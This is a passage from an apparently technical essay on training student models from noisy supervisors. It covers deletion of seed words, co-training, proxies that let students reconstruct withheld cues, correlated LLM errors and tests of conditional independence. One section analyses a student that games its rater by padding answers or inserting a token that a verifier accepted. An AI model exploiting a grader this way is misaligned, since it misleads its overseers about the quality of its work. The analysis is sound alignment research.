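In *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, Dong, Wang and Shang (2023) ran a more thorough experiment on deletion. (This is a different Dong from the one behind the car-logo example.) Their supervisor is a short list of "seed words" for each topic. A document gets the label of the topic whose seed words appear in it most often, and a document with no seed words gets no label. In a collection of newsgroup posts, this rule labelled a complaint about car options "computer" because it mentioned power windows, and a post about a court order "science" because it mentioned a circuit judge. Between 11% and 32% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

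Dong and colleagues used deletion to find the bad labels:

1. Train BERT, a language model from 2018, on the labelled documents with the seed words deleted.
2. Record the probability that the model gives to each document's label.
3. Keep the half of the labels with the highest probabilities.
4. Train a classifier on those, use it to label more documents, and add its most confident labels to the training set. Repeat this five times.

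Removing the seed word should let the model's scores separate correct labels from wrong ones. Suppose there are two topics, each label has a 0.2 chance of being flipped to the other topic, and the remaining words in a document determine its topic. If the errors look random once the seed word is removed, a correct label gets a score of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.2, so the wrong labels rank last. If the seed word is still in the text, the model can learn to be certain of every label, and the wrong labels no longer score lower.

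Dong and colleagues ran a control experiment to check that the structure of the errors was the problem. They took the same documents with their correct labels and flipped some labels at random, matching the seed rule's overall error rate, its error rate within each topic, and the rate at which it confused each pair of topics. A model trained on these labels was reliably more confident in the correct ones, while a model trained on the seed rule's own labels was not, even though the number of errors was the same. Deleting the seed words reduced the share of errors among the selected labels, whatever fraction of the labels they kept.

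For cases where nobody knows the seed words, they also tried the cruder method of deleting most of the words in each document at random. A long document may have only one or two seed words but a hundred others that suggest its topic, so deleting nine words in ten will probably remove the seeds and leave some of the others to learn from.

This is the percentage of documents that the final classifier got right:

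| Dataset | Wrong seed labels | All labels kept | Half kept, seeds visible | Half kept, seeds deleted | Half kept, random deletion | Only correct labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 16% | 83.9 | 82.2 | 84.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Newsgroups, 5 topics | 13% | 80.5 | 78.9 | 86.4 | 84.4 | 90.6 |
| New York Times, 5 topics | 11% | 87.8 | 88.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 97.0 |
| Newsgroups, 17 topics | 26% | 68.2 | 64.4 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 81.1 |
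| New York Times, 26 topics | 32% | 73.0 | 45.8 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 96.5 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 28% | 71.4 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 79.6 |

Selecting labels with the seeds visible was usually worse than keeping all the labels, and far worse on the hardest New York Times task. With the seeds deleted, the same selection method helped on all five topic datasets. It didn't help on the film reviews, where a typical text has 26 words and the rule labelled fewer than 1,000 texts. Random deletion beat keeping all the labels on every dataset, though its lead on the film reviews was smaller than the variation between runs.

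### Was it the seeds?

Random deletion might help for a reason unrelated to the supervisor's evidence, since training on damaged inputs is a standard way to stop a network from memorising its data. Dong and colleagues tested this on the two newsgroup tasks. They first deleted words at random but always kept the seeds. This left each document with only one or two more words than ordinary random deletion would, yet the results were significantly worse. They also tried deleting all the seeds before deleting other words at random, which improved on ordinary random deletion only slightly. So removing the seeds accounts for an important part of the benefit. Damaging the input in general probably accounts for some of the rest, since random deletion beat exact seed deletion on four of the six datasets.

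Other ways of discouraging memorisation worked less well. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was competitive only when it removed the network's whole representation of a word, which is nearly the same as deleting the word. Stopping training early was consistently worse on its own than when combined with random deletion.

Random deletion is a good way to find a seed rule's errors, but not always the best. When Dong and colleagues instead masked random words and had BERT fill the gaps, the final classifier got 76.7% of the film reviews right, compared with 73.6% for deletion. They tuned the replacement method's settings for the best result, so the comparison favours it. A rival method that selects labels by how early the model learns them also did well, scoring 94.6% on the five-topic New York Times task.

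The experiment supports the theory behind withholding evidence more than it supports the design itself. The student with the withheld view served as a filter, and its answers were not the final product. The tasks were also easy for people, and BERT is tiny by 2026 standards. No published study seems to have tested the full design with a current language model. Such a test could borrow this experiment's control and train three copies of a model on equally inaccurate labels: one with access to the supervisor's cue, one without it, and one whose labels contain only random flips. The closer the second copy's accuracy on the true labels is to the third's, the better the separation.

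### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a seed word removes the most obvious way to predict the label from the text. But the errors will look random only if, given the document's true topic, the remaining words don't help predict which seed words it contained. Topics are usually too broad for this to hold.

Posts about cars counted as sports posts in the newsgroup data. Suppose that 30% of hockey posts contain a sports seed and 1% contain a computer seed, while 5% of car posts contain a sports seed and another 5% mention windows:

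| | Hockey posts | Car posts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "sports" | 30% | 5% |
| Labelled "computer" | 1% | 5% |
| Wrong, among those with a label | 3% | 50% |

Deleting the seeds changes none of these numbers. The student can still tell a car post from a hockey post by words such as "engine" and "seats", so it learns that a car post is as likely to be about computers as about sports. Finer topics would help. If cars had their own topic, the 50% would become that topic's ordinary error rate, which would move the cut-off but would not necessarily change the ranking.

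The deletion itself can also reveal the label. Dong and colleagues removed only the seed words of each document's assigned topic. If a post mentioned "windows" twice and "hockey" once, the rule labelled it "computer", and "hockey" stayed in the text. But deletion had removed "hockey" from every post labelled "sports", so in the edited training set the word became evidence *against* that label. This probably did little harm here, since one or two seed words usually decide a label and few documents would contain seeds from competing topics. Deleting every topic's seed words from every document would easily avoid the problem. In general, the editing should follow the same rule whatever label the supervisor gave.

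### When no single word produced the label

Dong and colleagues also tried random deletion with X-Class, which labels a document by comparing a language model's representation of the text with its representation of each topic. They found no significant improvement, which they attribute to the labels coming from similarity to the topic rather than from matching particular words. If the whole text contributes to the label, any part the student keeps is also part of the supervisor's evidence, so deletion cannot withhold all of that evidence unless it removes the whole text.

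A student can still learn from such labels. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (Charoenphakdee, Wanvarie and colleagues, 2019) started with a few keywords, such as "support", "hope" and "great", and added words with similar meanings. It gave a positive label to the documents most similar to the expanded list. The student was a small neural network that took the same documents as input.

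Their theory assumes that the documents with a positive label are a mixture of typical positives and typical negatives, and likewise for the documents with a negative label. This amounts to assuming that the errors depend only on the true class. But a positive document gets a negative label precisely because its words are unlike the keywords, and the student reads those words. The assumption is therefore false almost by construction. This is how well the student ranked documents anyway, measured by AUC:

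| Task | Keyword similarity alone | Student | Same student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.817 | 0.881 | 0.936 |
| Customer reviews | 0.553 | 0.712 | 0.785 |
| Opinions in the MPQA corpus | 0.636 | 0.804 | 0.868 |
| Reviews from Amazon, Yelp and IMDb | 0.624 | 0.760 | 0.811 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey | 0.950 | 0.964 | 0.990 |

The student beat the keyword ranking on every task even though nobody withheld evidence from it. Expansion could explain the gain, as could the student's tendency to learn patterns that hold across many documents. On four of the tasks, the student still scored 3 to 8 points below one trained on correct labels. That gap includes the effect of any errors it learned from the keywords, but noisy labels would lower its score even if their errors were random.

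The cut-off is harder to learn than the ranking. Charoenphakdee and colleagues argue that choosing the best cut-off is impossible without further assumptions, because the number of truly positive documents can't be determined from the keywords. In the main comparison, they gave every method the true share of positives and let it accept that share of the documents. About 11% of the newsgroup posts were about baseball or hockey. The student's F1 score, which combines the share of accepted posts that are relevant with the share of relevant posts that are accepted, was 0.91 with the cut-off set for 10% and 0.53 with it set for 50%.

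### A name and the words around it

Some sentences split naturally into two views. In *Unsupervised Models for Named Entity Classification* (1999), Collins and Singer sorted names from the *New York Times* into people, organisations and places. One view was the spelling of the name, and the other was its context, a nearby word that described it. In "Maury Cooper, a vice president", the context is "president".

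The supervisor was a set of seven spelling rules. Three labelled New York, California and U.S. as places. The others covered names containing "Mr." or "Incorporated", and two large companies. These rules labelled some of about 89,000 examples, and the algorithm looked for contexts that occurred with one label at least 95% of the time. It then used those contexts to label more names, learned new spelling rules from those names, and repeated the process. It added at most five rules of each kind for each label in the first round, and raised that limit by five in every later round.

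Collins and Singer compared this with two methods that put spelling and context together:

| Method | Separate views? | Limit on new rules? | Names classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (Yarowsky) | No | No | 81.3% |
| Cautious version | No | Yes | 91.2% |
| Co-training version | Yes | Yes | 91.3% |

Gradually adding rules raised accuracy by almost ten points, while separating the views added only a tenth of a point, or about one name in a test set of 877. Collins and Singer still considered the separation the more important change because it made theoretical analysis possible.

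That isn't strong evidence against separating the views. Separation is meant to protect the student from the supervisor's mistakes, and the seven rules made very few. A name containing "Mr." almost always belongs to a person, and where no rule applied, the supervisor gave no label. The two views weren't independent either. For example, "Mr." will never appear with the context "actress". But a rule that doesn't cover actresses only leaves the student with fewer examples of them, whereas a rule that labelled them as organisations would teach it something false.

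Other early studies had mixed results. *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* found that algorithms that used a natural split outperformed those that did not. Pierce and Cardie (2001), in *Limitations of Co-Training for Natural Language Learning from Large Datasets*, used co-training to find simple noun phrases. It closed 36% of the gap in error between the starting classifier and one trained on a fully labelled dataset, but then mistakes in the automatic labels hindered further progress. They proposed having a person correct those mistakes. Ng and Cardie (2003), in *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views*, found that on a language task with no natural split, two methods that used all the features together outperformed co-training and were less sensitive to their settings.

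All of these algorithms pass labels back and forth, so errors can spread in a way that a single round of training from a fixed supervisor would avoid. Still, the studies suggest that splitting a text arbitrarily is a poor substitute for finding two views that were already separate.

### Two documents about one thing

Using two documents may separate the views more cleanly than using two parts of one document. Web pages and the links to them are the classic example. An email's subject line and body are a weaker example because the same person writes both. The separation depends mainly on how the information got into each document.

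Suppose the question is whether a scientific finding will hold up. The supervisor reads the referees' reports on the paper, and the student reads the paper itself. These are different texts by different people, but the referees formed their opinions by reading the paper. If good graphs impress them, their reports will be kinder to papers with good graphs, and the student can see the graphs. Withholding the reports from the student hides very little, because the cue is in its own view. We can draw the two situations as arrows:

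- truth → paper → reports → label
- truth → paper, and separately truth → second laboratory's data → label

In the first case, the paper influences the label directly, so the two are not independent even when the truth is known. In the second case, only the truth connects them, provided the second laboratory hasn't copied the first one's methods or made the same mistakes. It is therefore much more useful for the label to come from separate evidence than from a separate author.

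This also makes the example of X-rays and radiologists' notes less promising, because the radiologist writes the notes while looking at the X-ray. A rule that searches the notes for "pneumonia" will wrongly flag "no sign of pneumonia", which radiologists probably write most often when something in the X-ray made them consider pneumonia. The rule's errors would then cluster on X-rays with a certain look, so the student could learn them.

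Even documents from separate sources share a subject. If referees are stricter in one field than in another, or court records are less complete for one kind of crime, the supervisor's error rate varies with the subject, which the student can almost certainly detect. One could train a separate student within each subject or estimate α and β for each. But this requires knowing which divisions matter and having error rates for every one.

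### Notes and tools that only the supervisor has

The supervisor could instead get extra material, such as search results, a database or a program that runs code, while the student gets only the question. The news example uses this arrangement, which is the most practical for many current tasks because nobody has to split an existing text.

The method requires the supervisor's tools to fail at the same rate on every kind of question the student can recognise, both among questions whose true answer is yes and among those whose true answer is no. Real tools don't meet this condition. For example, a search engine finds less about obscure people and recent events, and less in smaller languages. If the supervisor answers "false" whenever the search comes back empty, the student will learn to treat claims about obscure people as false. Letting the supervisor abstain when the search fails is safer.

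The supervisor also has to read the question, so the two views always overlap. One way to reduce the overlap is to split the work. One person or model rewrites "Shocking new figures reveal that the factory has been quietly shedding staff" as "Did the factory employ fewer people in 2025 than in 2024?" Another researches the neutral question without seeing the original. The supervisor can no longer react to the word "shocking", so the student can't learn to exploit that reaction. But the neutral question still shows what the claim is about, so a supervisor with a prejudice about the factory will recognise it. Rewriting can also introduce errors, for instance by dropping a qualification that made the original true.

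Sometimes the experimenter can make a cue random on purpose. Suppose the supervisor compares two answers, chooses the better one 70% of the time, and otherwise picks whichever answer appears first. Shuffle the order for every comparison and don't tell the student what it was. Each pair now has the same chance of a wrong label:

α = β = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The condition holds exactly here, because a coin flip determined the order and nothing in the answers can predict it. A supervisor will probably fall back on the order more often when two answers are close. If it does so for 10% of easy pairs and 60% of close ones, the flip rates are 5% and 30%. These rates differ between pairs but are equal in both directions, so a cut-off of one half still picks the better answer. This works for only a few cues, because the experimenter must be able to set the cue without changing what the supervisor is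 judging.

### When the student writes what the supervisor reads

Many language models learn from ratings of their own answers. An answer's length, tone or apparent confidence may sway the supervisor who rates it. These cues can't be withheld from the student because they are part of the answers it writes.

In the earlier exam example, the supervisor passed long answers 10 points more often than short ones, whether or not they were right. Now let the student choose the length. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its chance of passing is

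- 0.1 + 0.7p if it is short
- 0.2 + 0.7p if it is long

Making an answer long therefore raises its chance of passing as much as making it 14 percentage points more likely to be right (0.1 divided by 0.7). Suppose padding makes the student less accurate, so that it gets 60% of questions right with short answers and 50% with long ones. The short answers pass 52% of the time and the long ones 55%, so training favours the long ones. α + β is 0.3 for both kinds of answer, and a supervisor with the same sum but constant error rates would have taught the student to prefer short answers.

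A student that writes its own answers can also make a rare cue common, as happened with the verifier that accepted anything containing "python". So α and β would have to be the same for every answer the student could be trained to write, including kinds nobody has seen yet. The difficulty is smaller when the student only judges answers by other writers, because it can't make a cue more common. But it still has to read the answer, which usually contains the cue.

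The student can't avoid the cue, so the remaining option is to hide it from the *supervisor*. For a mathematics problem, the supervisor might see only the final number. For a factual question, another model could rewrite every answer at the same length and in the same tone before anyone rates it. Rewriting keeps simple padding and bluster from influencing the rating, but the student may learn to write things that survive it, such as an invented detail that makes an answer more convincing. Making the tone uniform also removes honest warnings that an answer might be wrong.

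A more thorough separation would have the supervisor answer the question from its own sources, without seeing the student's answer. A simple comparison then decides whether the two agree. The student's style can't influence the result, so the student does best by giving the answer the supervisor is most likely to give. That answer is right as long as, for every kind of question the student can recognise, the supervisor is more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong one. But if most supervisors share a misconception about some subject, the student will learn to repeat it. When the question is about a future event, the outcome can replace the supervisor's answer, and the student's style can't influence that either.

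Judging an answer by whether it agrees with a separate one works only where two good answers should match. Two good essays on the same question may have little in common, so someone has to read each one. An essay's organisation and tone may sway that reader unfairly, but they are also part of its quality, so a supervisor who never saw them could not judge the essay properly.

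## Students that reconstruct the withheld evidence

A student can get round deletion by guessing the missing word from its context. The seed rule of Dong and colleagues labelled the newsgroup complaint about car options "computer" because it mentioned power windows. If we delete "windows", the post still discusses cruise control and power seats, and one of its sentences breaks off at "i like my power". A reader who knows cars can guess the missing word, and a language model like BERT probably can too, since it learned much of what it knows by filling in missing words. A student that guesses "windows" can also predict the label "computer", and so learn the supervisor's mistake without seeing the word that caused it.

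The remaining car words are a proxy because they help predict the withheld evidence even for someone who already knows the post's true topic. Removing more of the text also removes proxies. When Dong and colleagues deleted most of this post's words at random, they removed every word about cars, but also almost everything that could identify the true topic.

### How good a guess has to be

The news example shows how accurate such a guess must be to do harm. The supervisor still researches 60% of claims and goes by the outlet's reputation for the rest. The student sees only the text, but outlets have house styles, and from the style the student can tell whether an outlet is reputable with accuracy r. (In the earlier example, headlines in capitals gave an r of 0.8.) The student's score for a claim is then

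0.6η + 0.4 × (guessed chance that the outlet is reputable)

The guessed chance is r if the style looks reputable and 1 − r if it doesn't. Now compare a claim that is 60% likely to be true, in a disreputable style, with one that is 40% likely to be true, in a reputable style:

| Accuracy r | Score of the 60% claim | Score of the 40% claim | Largest difference in η that style can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
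| 0.5 (pure guessing) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The student ranks the better claim first only while r is below 0.65. Above that, it ranks the worse claim first and, with a 0.5 cut-off, also calls the better claim false and the worse one true. Setting the two scores equal gives the formula for the last column, ⅔ × (2r − 1).

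This calculation assumes that the supervisor's decision to research a claim doesn't depend on the claim's text, that the student recognises both kinds of outlet equally well, and that the student has enough labels to learn the score exactly. It still holds if reputable outlets are right more often, because η already includes whatever the style reveals about the truth, and the supervisor's habit adds a separate term.

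The accuracy r depends on the student as well as on the text, so a separation that works for one student can fail for a more capable one, even with the same data and supervisor. A more capable student may also be better at judging the claim, which moves η towards 0 or 1 and widens the difference between true and false claims. Even at r = 1, style can't reverse a difference of more than 0.67. The separation weakens if the student's ability to recognise outlets improves faster than its ability to recognise the truth.

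### Recognising an outlet by its prose

For news, the outlet is probably the easier of the two to recognise. Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, studied 1,627 articles from nine publishers, which journalists at BuzzFeed had fact-checked. Three of the publishers were mainstream and six were hyperpartisan, meaning extremely one-sided. The classifier used only features of style, such as readability scores and short sequences of letters. It distinguished hyperpartisan articles from mainstream ones with 75% accuracy on publishers that were not in its training data.

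The same kind of classifier was right only 55% of the time at telling accurate hyperpartisan articles from inaccurate ones, while calling every article accurate would have scored 61%. Being hyperpartisan isn't the same as having a bad reputation, but if r were 0.75, style could cancel a difference of 0.33 in η. The student would then have a fairly good idea of the outlet but could barely tell whether the article was accurate.

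In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) study a case closer to the running example. They collected 34,737 articles that the website AllSides had rated as left, centre or right, and removed the names of authors and outlets from the text. Then they trained BERT to predict which of 73 outlets had published each article. It was right 80% of the time, whereas always guessing the most common outlet would have been right 10% of the time.

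Baly and colleagues also trained BERT to predict the political leaning of each article, and tested it on 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. When the training data included other articles from those outlets, it got 79.8% right. When they left those outlets out of the training data, it got 36.8% right on the same test articles, which is worse than always giving the most common answer (41.7%). The classifier had apparently learned to recognise outlets and recall their leanings, but little about how a left-wing or right-wing article reads. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a gap of 43 points is too large to be due to chance.

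More powerful models may be more prone to this. According to Baly and colleagues, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2019) found that propaganda detectors also made many more errors on unfamiliar sources, and that the increase was larger for models that could represent more complex patterns.

The example also assumes that the outlet can sway the supervisor, which is realistic too. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025), a language model judged the political leaning of YouTube videos from their titles, with and without the channel's name. It labeled "Is capitalism actually broken?" liberal from the title alone, but neutral when it was also given the name of the channel, the educational channel TED-Ed. Such a change isn't necessarily a mistake, because a video's source can be useful evidence. But a student trained on these labels could learn to reproduce the effect of the channel's name from any clues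 to the channel in the title.

### Hidden traits in comments, tweets and X-rays

Privacy research offers more evidence about what information models can infer from text after someone has tried to remove that information. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer personal attributes such as age, income and location. In one illustrative example, a commenter complained about always waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

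GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes. Larger models in the same family did better. Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. A guess counted as right if it matched the judgement of the researchers, who could also see the forum where each comment appeared.

Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that removed the places, people, organisations, dates and numbers it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, although the tool had tried to remove every mention of a place. The effect depended on how hard the attribute had been for a person to work out:

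| Difficulty for a person | GPT-4, original comments | GPT-4, anonymised comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Deletion roughly halved accuracy on the easiest cases, where people tend to state the attribute outright, but reduced it much less where the clues were indirect. Level 4 is an exception because those cases often depended on a name that a person would have to look up, such as that of a local event, and the anonymiser could remove the name. Deleting a supervisor's cue from the student's text probably also removes the explicit mentions and leaves most of the hints.

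GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer research has moved from guessing a writer's traits to identifying the writer, as in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) and *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026). A student that could identify a journalist would often also know the outlet.

Another approach leaves the text alone and trains the student to ignore the cue. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried this on tweets. One network learned a simple task, such as predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative. A second network, the adversary, tried to work out the writer's race from the first network's internal representation of the tweet, and the first network also learned to make the adversary fail. (The race labels were themselves estimates, based on dialect and location.)

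By the end of training, the adversary identified race no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a fresh network of the adversary's design on its representations. The fresh network identified race correctly 56% of the time when the main task was sentiment, and 63% of the time when it was detecting whether a tweet mentioned another user. These accuracies are only slightly above chance, but they show that the representations still contained information about race that the adversary had missed.

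Sometimes nobody can identify the proxy. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, a task radiologists generally believe to be impossible. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, even on datasets from other hospitals.

Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. Removing bone density information from the images made little difference, and in most cases the networks did nearly as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. They even did well on images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was visible.

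Suppose a rule for labelling X-rays from radiologists' notes misses more diagnoses among Black patients, perhaps because their notes are shorter. Withholding the notes and the patient's race from the student would not make these errors look random, because the student could still learn from the images which patients they tend to affect. The experimenter could not fix this by deleting the part of the image that reveals race, since no single part seems to reveal it.

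Some kinds of data reveal less. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but were less accurate on race and did not generalise well to other hospitals. Their predictions of race seemed to rely on known differences between the groups of patients, which an experimenter could at least measure. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models could learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

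### Learning the supervisor's habits from many labels

In the studies above, the clues to a hidden attribute were in the case itself or in one person's writing, but clues can also be spread across a whole training set. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples that each gave the distance or direction between a famous city and a place with a name like "City 50337". The distances were noisy, and every famous city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place it was paired with. No single example revealed where City 50337 was, but the model could often say afterwards that it was Paris, and answer questions about its country and food.

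In another task, models that had seen only individual coin flips could state how biased each coin was. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. Both were unreliable on some tasks, and smaller models learning complex patterns did worst.

A supervisor's labels are clues of the same kind. Thousands of them together may reveal that the supervisor favours reputable outlets, even though a single label reveals almost nothing about how it works. BERT, in the experiment by Baly and colleagues, seems to have learned about outlets one by one, since it failed on new ones. A student that learned the supervisor's general habit could do more damage, because it could extend the bias to outlets that the supervisor had never labelled. It could use what it learned about an outlet's reputation in pretraining to predict how the supervisor would have judged it. These experiments were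 not designed to infer a supervisor's habits, so it is uncertain how readily current models would do this.

### Mistakes the student already shares

A student can also share the supervisor's errors without inferring anything about the withheld evidence. If both are language models, they probably learned from much of the same text, including the same myths.

Suppose the supervisor has learned a popular health myth and is so confident in it that it labels every claim repeating the myth "true" without doing any research. For these claims, β is 1. Hiding the outlet and the research notes makes no difference, because the claim's wording identifies the myth. In EleutherAI's terms, the student's prior would normally favour the truth, but here it favours the myth, as do the labels.

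Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, and looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong:

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | If models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
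| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their wrong answers. They also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for these factors. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and their students gained less from supervisors that resembled them.

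The comparison with random picking probably exaggerates the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never read the same book would agree on their mistakes more often than by chance. Kim and colleagues also didn't isolate the effect of shared training data. But for a student, the cause matters less than the fact that its errors are far from independent of a second model's.

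Choosing a supervisor from another company may not avoid the problem either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

These correlations weaken the arrangement in which the supervisor answers a question separately and a program checks whether the student's answer matches. Kim and colleagues tested something very similar by grading models against the answers of another model, the judge. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers right whenever it had made the same mistake. This effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. The judge underrated more accurate models, which are in the position of a strong student with a weaker supervisor, because it marked their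 correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

### Whether the student uses what it can infer

These results show that students can often infer a cue, or already share an error. One reply is that training won't necessarily make a student use a cue it can infer. Gichoya and colleagues make a similar distinction. They are concerned that a model for some other purpose might use race without anybody noticing, and write that the ability to predict race is not in itself the important issue.

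Training rewards a student for predicting the labels, so we can work out what it gains by using its guess. In the news example, the style moves the student's score up or down by 0.4 × (r − ½), compared with a student that ignores it. Using the style therefore lowers the average squared error in predicting the labels by

0.16 × (r − ½)²

For a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, the squared error without the style is 0.25. A guess at the style that is right 55% of the time lowers this error by about 0.2%, one that is right 75% of the time lowers it by 4%, and a perfect one lowers it by 16%. A student with limited data might never learn to use a guess that helps by 0.2%, but it would probably learn to use one that helps by 4%. The reply is therefore most convincing for students that can barely infer the style, though with unlimited data even those students would do best by using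 their guesses.

Some of Elazar and Goldberg's other results fit this pattern. They first trained networks without an adversary, on data where race was unrelated to sentiment. A new network could still recover race from the representations 64.5% of the time, which shows that a network can encode an attribute it has no reason to use. They then made race a good predictor of sentiment in the data. Recovery rose to 73.5%, and accuracy on sentiment rose from 67.4% to 79.5%, probably because the network had begun to use race.

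The same change with gender had no such effect on mention detection, where accuracy went from 77.5% to 76.8%. A network trained directly to predict gender from tweets was right only 67.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for race, so there was less to gain from guessing gender. The comparison covers only a few small networks on two tasks, and other differences between the datasets could explain the result.

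The classifier of Baly and colleagues clearly used the outlet, but the outlet was an unusually strong cue. Only 3% of articles had a different leaning from their outlet's, so recognising the outlet was almost as good as knowing the answer. The cue is less useful in the news example. Students sometimes don't learn to use a weak cue, as with the "python" rule that applied only half the time. The larger students of Burns and colleagues also copied fewer errors, although they were presumably better at inferring cues. None of these experiments varied how well a student could infer the cue while keeping the supervisor's labels the same, so they don't show how accurate a guess has to be before a student starts to rely on it.

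An experimenter who knows the cue for each training case can train the student not to use it. Baly and colleagues did this by showing BERT articles in threes. Two had the same leaning but came from different outlets, and the third came from the same outlet as one of them but had a different leaning. BERT learned to represent the two with the same leaning as more alike than the two from the same outlet. This raised its accuracy on unfamiliar outlets from 36.8% to 51.4%, while an adversary like Elazar and Goldberg's raised it to 46.2%. Both methods used AllSides's ratings of individual articles. If the supervisor instead judged articles by their outlet's reputation, its labels would be biased towards that reputation, and some of the threes would mislead the student.

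## Testing whether the student's view is independent of the supervisor's errors

Even after withholding the supervisor's evidence, an experimenter may not know whether the student's view is independent of the supervisor's label given the truth. A well-known theorem rules out any general-purpose test of conditional independence. It applies when the truth is a continuous score, but not when it is a yes/no answer.

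### The no-free-lunch theorem

Take three variables A, B and C, each of which may be a list of numbers, and suppose that their joint distribution has a density, so that all three are continuous. Someone has n independent samples and wants to know whether A and B are independent given C. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved the following:

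*If a test reports dependence with probability at most 5% under every such distribution in which A and B are independent given C, then it also reports dependence with probability at most 5% under every such distribution in which they are not.*

The same holds for any other false-alarm rate or sample size, for tests that use random numbers, and for variables with known bounds. A test that controls false alarms this strictly is therefore no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence 5% of the time.

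The proof hides the value of one variable inside another. Suppose C is the true quality of an essay, A is 1 if the essay is long and 0 if it is short, and B is the supervisor's grade. Long essays get better grades than short ones of the same quality, so A and B are dependent given C. Now change the data by writing the value of A into the twelfth decimal place of C, so that a long essay of quality 71.38 becomes one of quality 71.380000000001. The exact value of the new C reveals the length, so the length can't add anything to a prediction of the grade, and A and B are now independent given C. But the numbers have hardly changed, so a test that detected dependence in the original data will wrongly report it here too. If a test is sensitive to the twelfth decimal place, A can be written in a later one.

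Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a shorter proof of a similar result, for tests that must control false alarms under every distribution, continuous or not. Suppose we draw a list of ten million essays, then draw the sample of 500 from that list with replacement. No two essays on the list have exactly the same quality, so within the list, quality determines both length and grade, making them trivially independent given quality. A valid test must therefore report dependence in these samples at most 5% of the time. But a sample from the list differs from a fresh sample only if some essay comes up twice, which happens at most 1.25% of the time. So the test can detect dependence in fresh samples at most 6.25% of the time, and a longer list brings this limit arbitrarily close to 5%.

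The test fails because it has to work for a huge number of independent distributions at once, and a mixture of them can closely resemble a dependent one. Shah and Peters show that this can happen even when the dependent distribution stays a fixed distance from every independent one, as measured by how differently two distributions assign probabilities.

*Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) shows that the theorem still holds if A and B take only a few values each, as long as C is continuous. The difficulty therefore comes from C being continuous. The distributions that defeat the test are "wildly discontinuous" in C, meaning that two essays of almost identical quality can behave completely differently. If C takes only a few values, each value recurs many times in the data, and information can't be hidden in C's digits.

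### If the truth is yes or no, and known

In the withheld-evidence design, the conditioning variable is the true answer, which has only two values for a yes/no question. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, however long or complicated the student's view is. As Shah and Peters note, the problem splits into two ordinary tests of independence between view and label, one among the true claims and one among the false ones.

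A permutation test can do both. It uses any measure of how well the view predicts the label, and computes that measure on the real data. It then shuffles the labels separately among the true claims and among the false claims, recomputes the measure, and repeats this many times. If the label is independent of the view given the truth, the real labels are equivalent to one more shuffle, so their score will exceed 95% of the shuffled scores no more than about 5% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this holds for every sample size and every choice of measure, even the accuracy of a neural network that takes the whole text as input.

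The same method works when the truth has several categories, or when the experimenter wants to test each subject separately, but it needs more data. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of cases the best possible test requires for a yes/no label and a yes/no feature. When there are already many groups, having ten times as many requires about seven times as many cases. The paper's test can use only groups with at least four cases.

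### Counting what raters reveal without the truth

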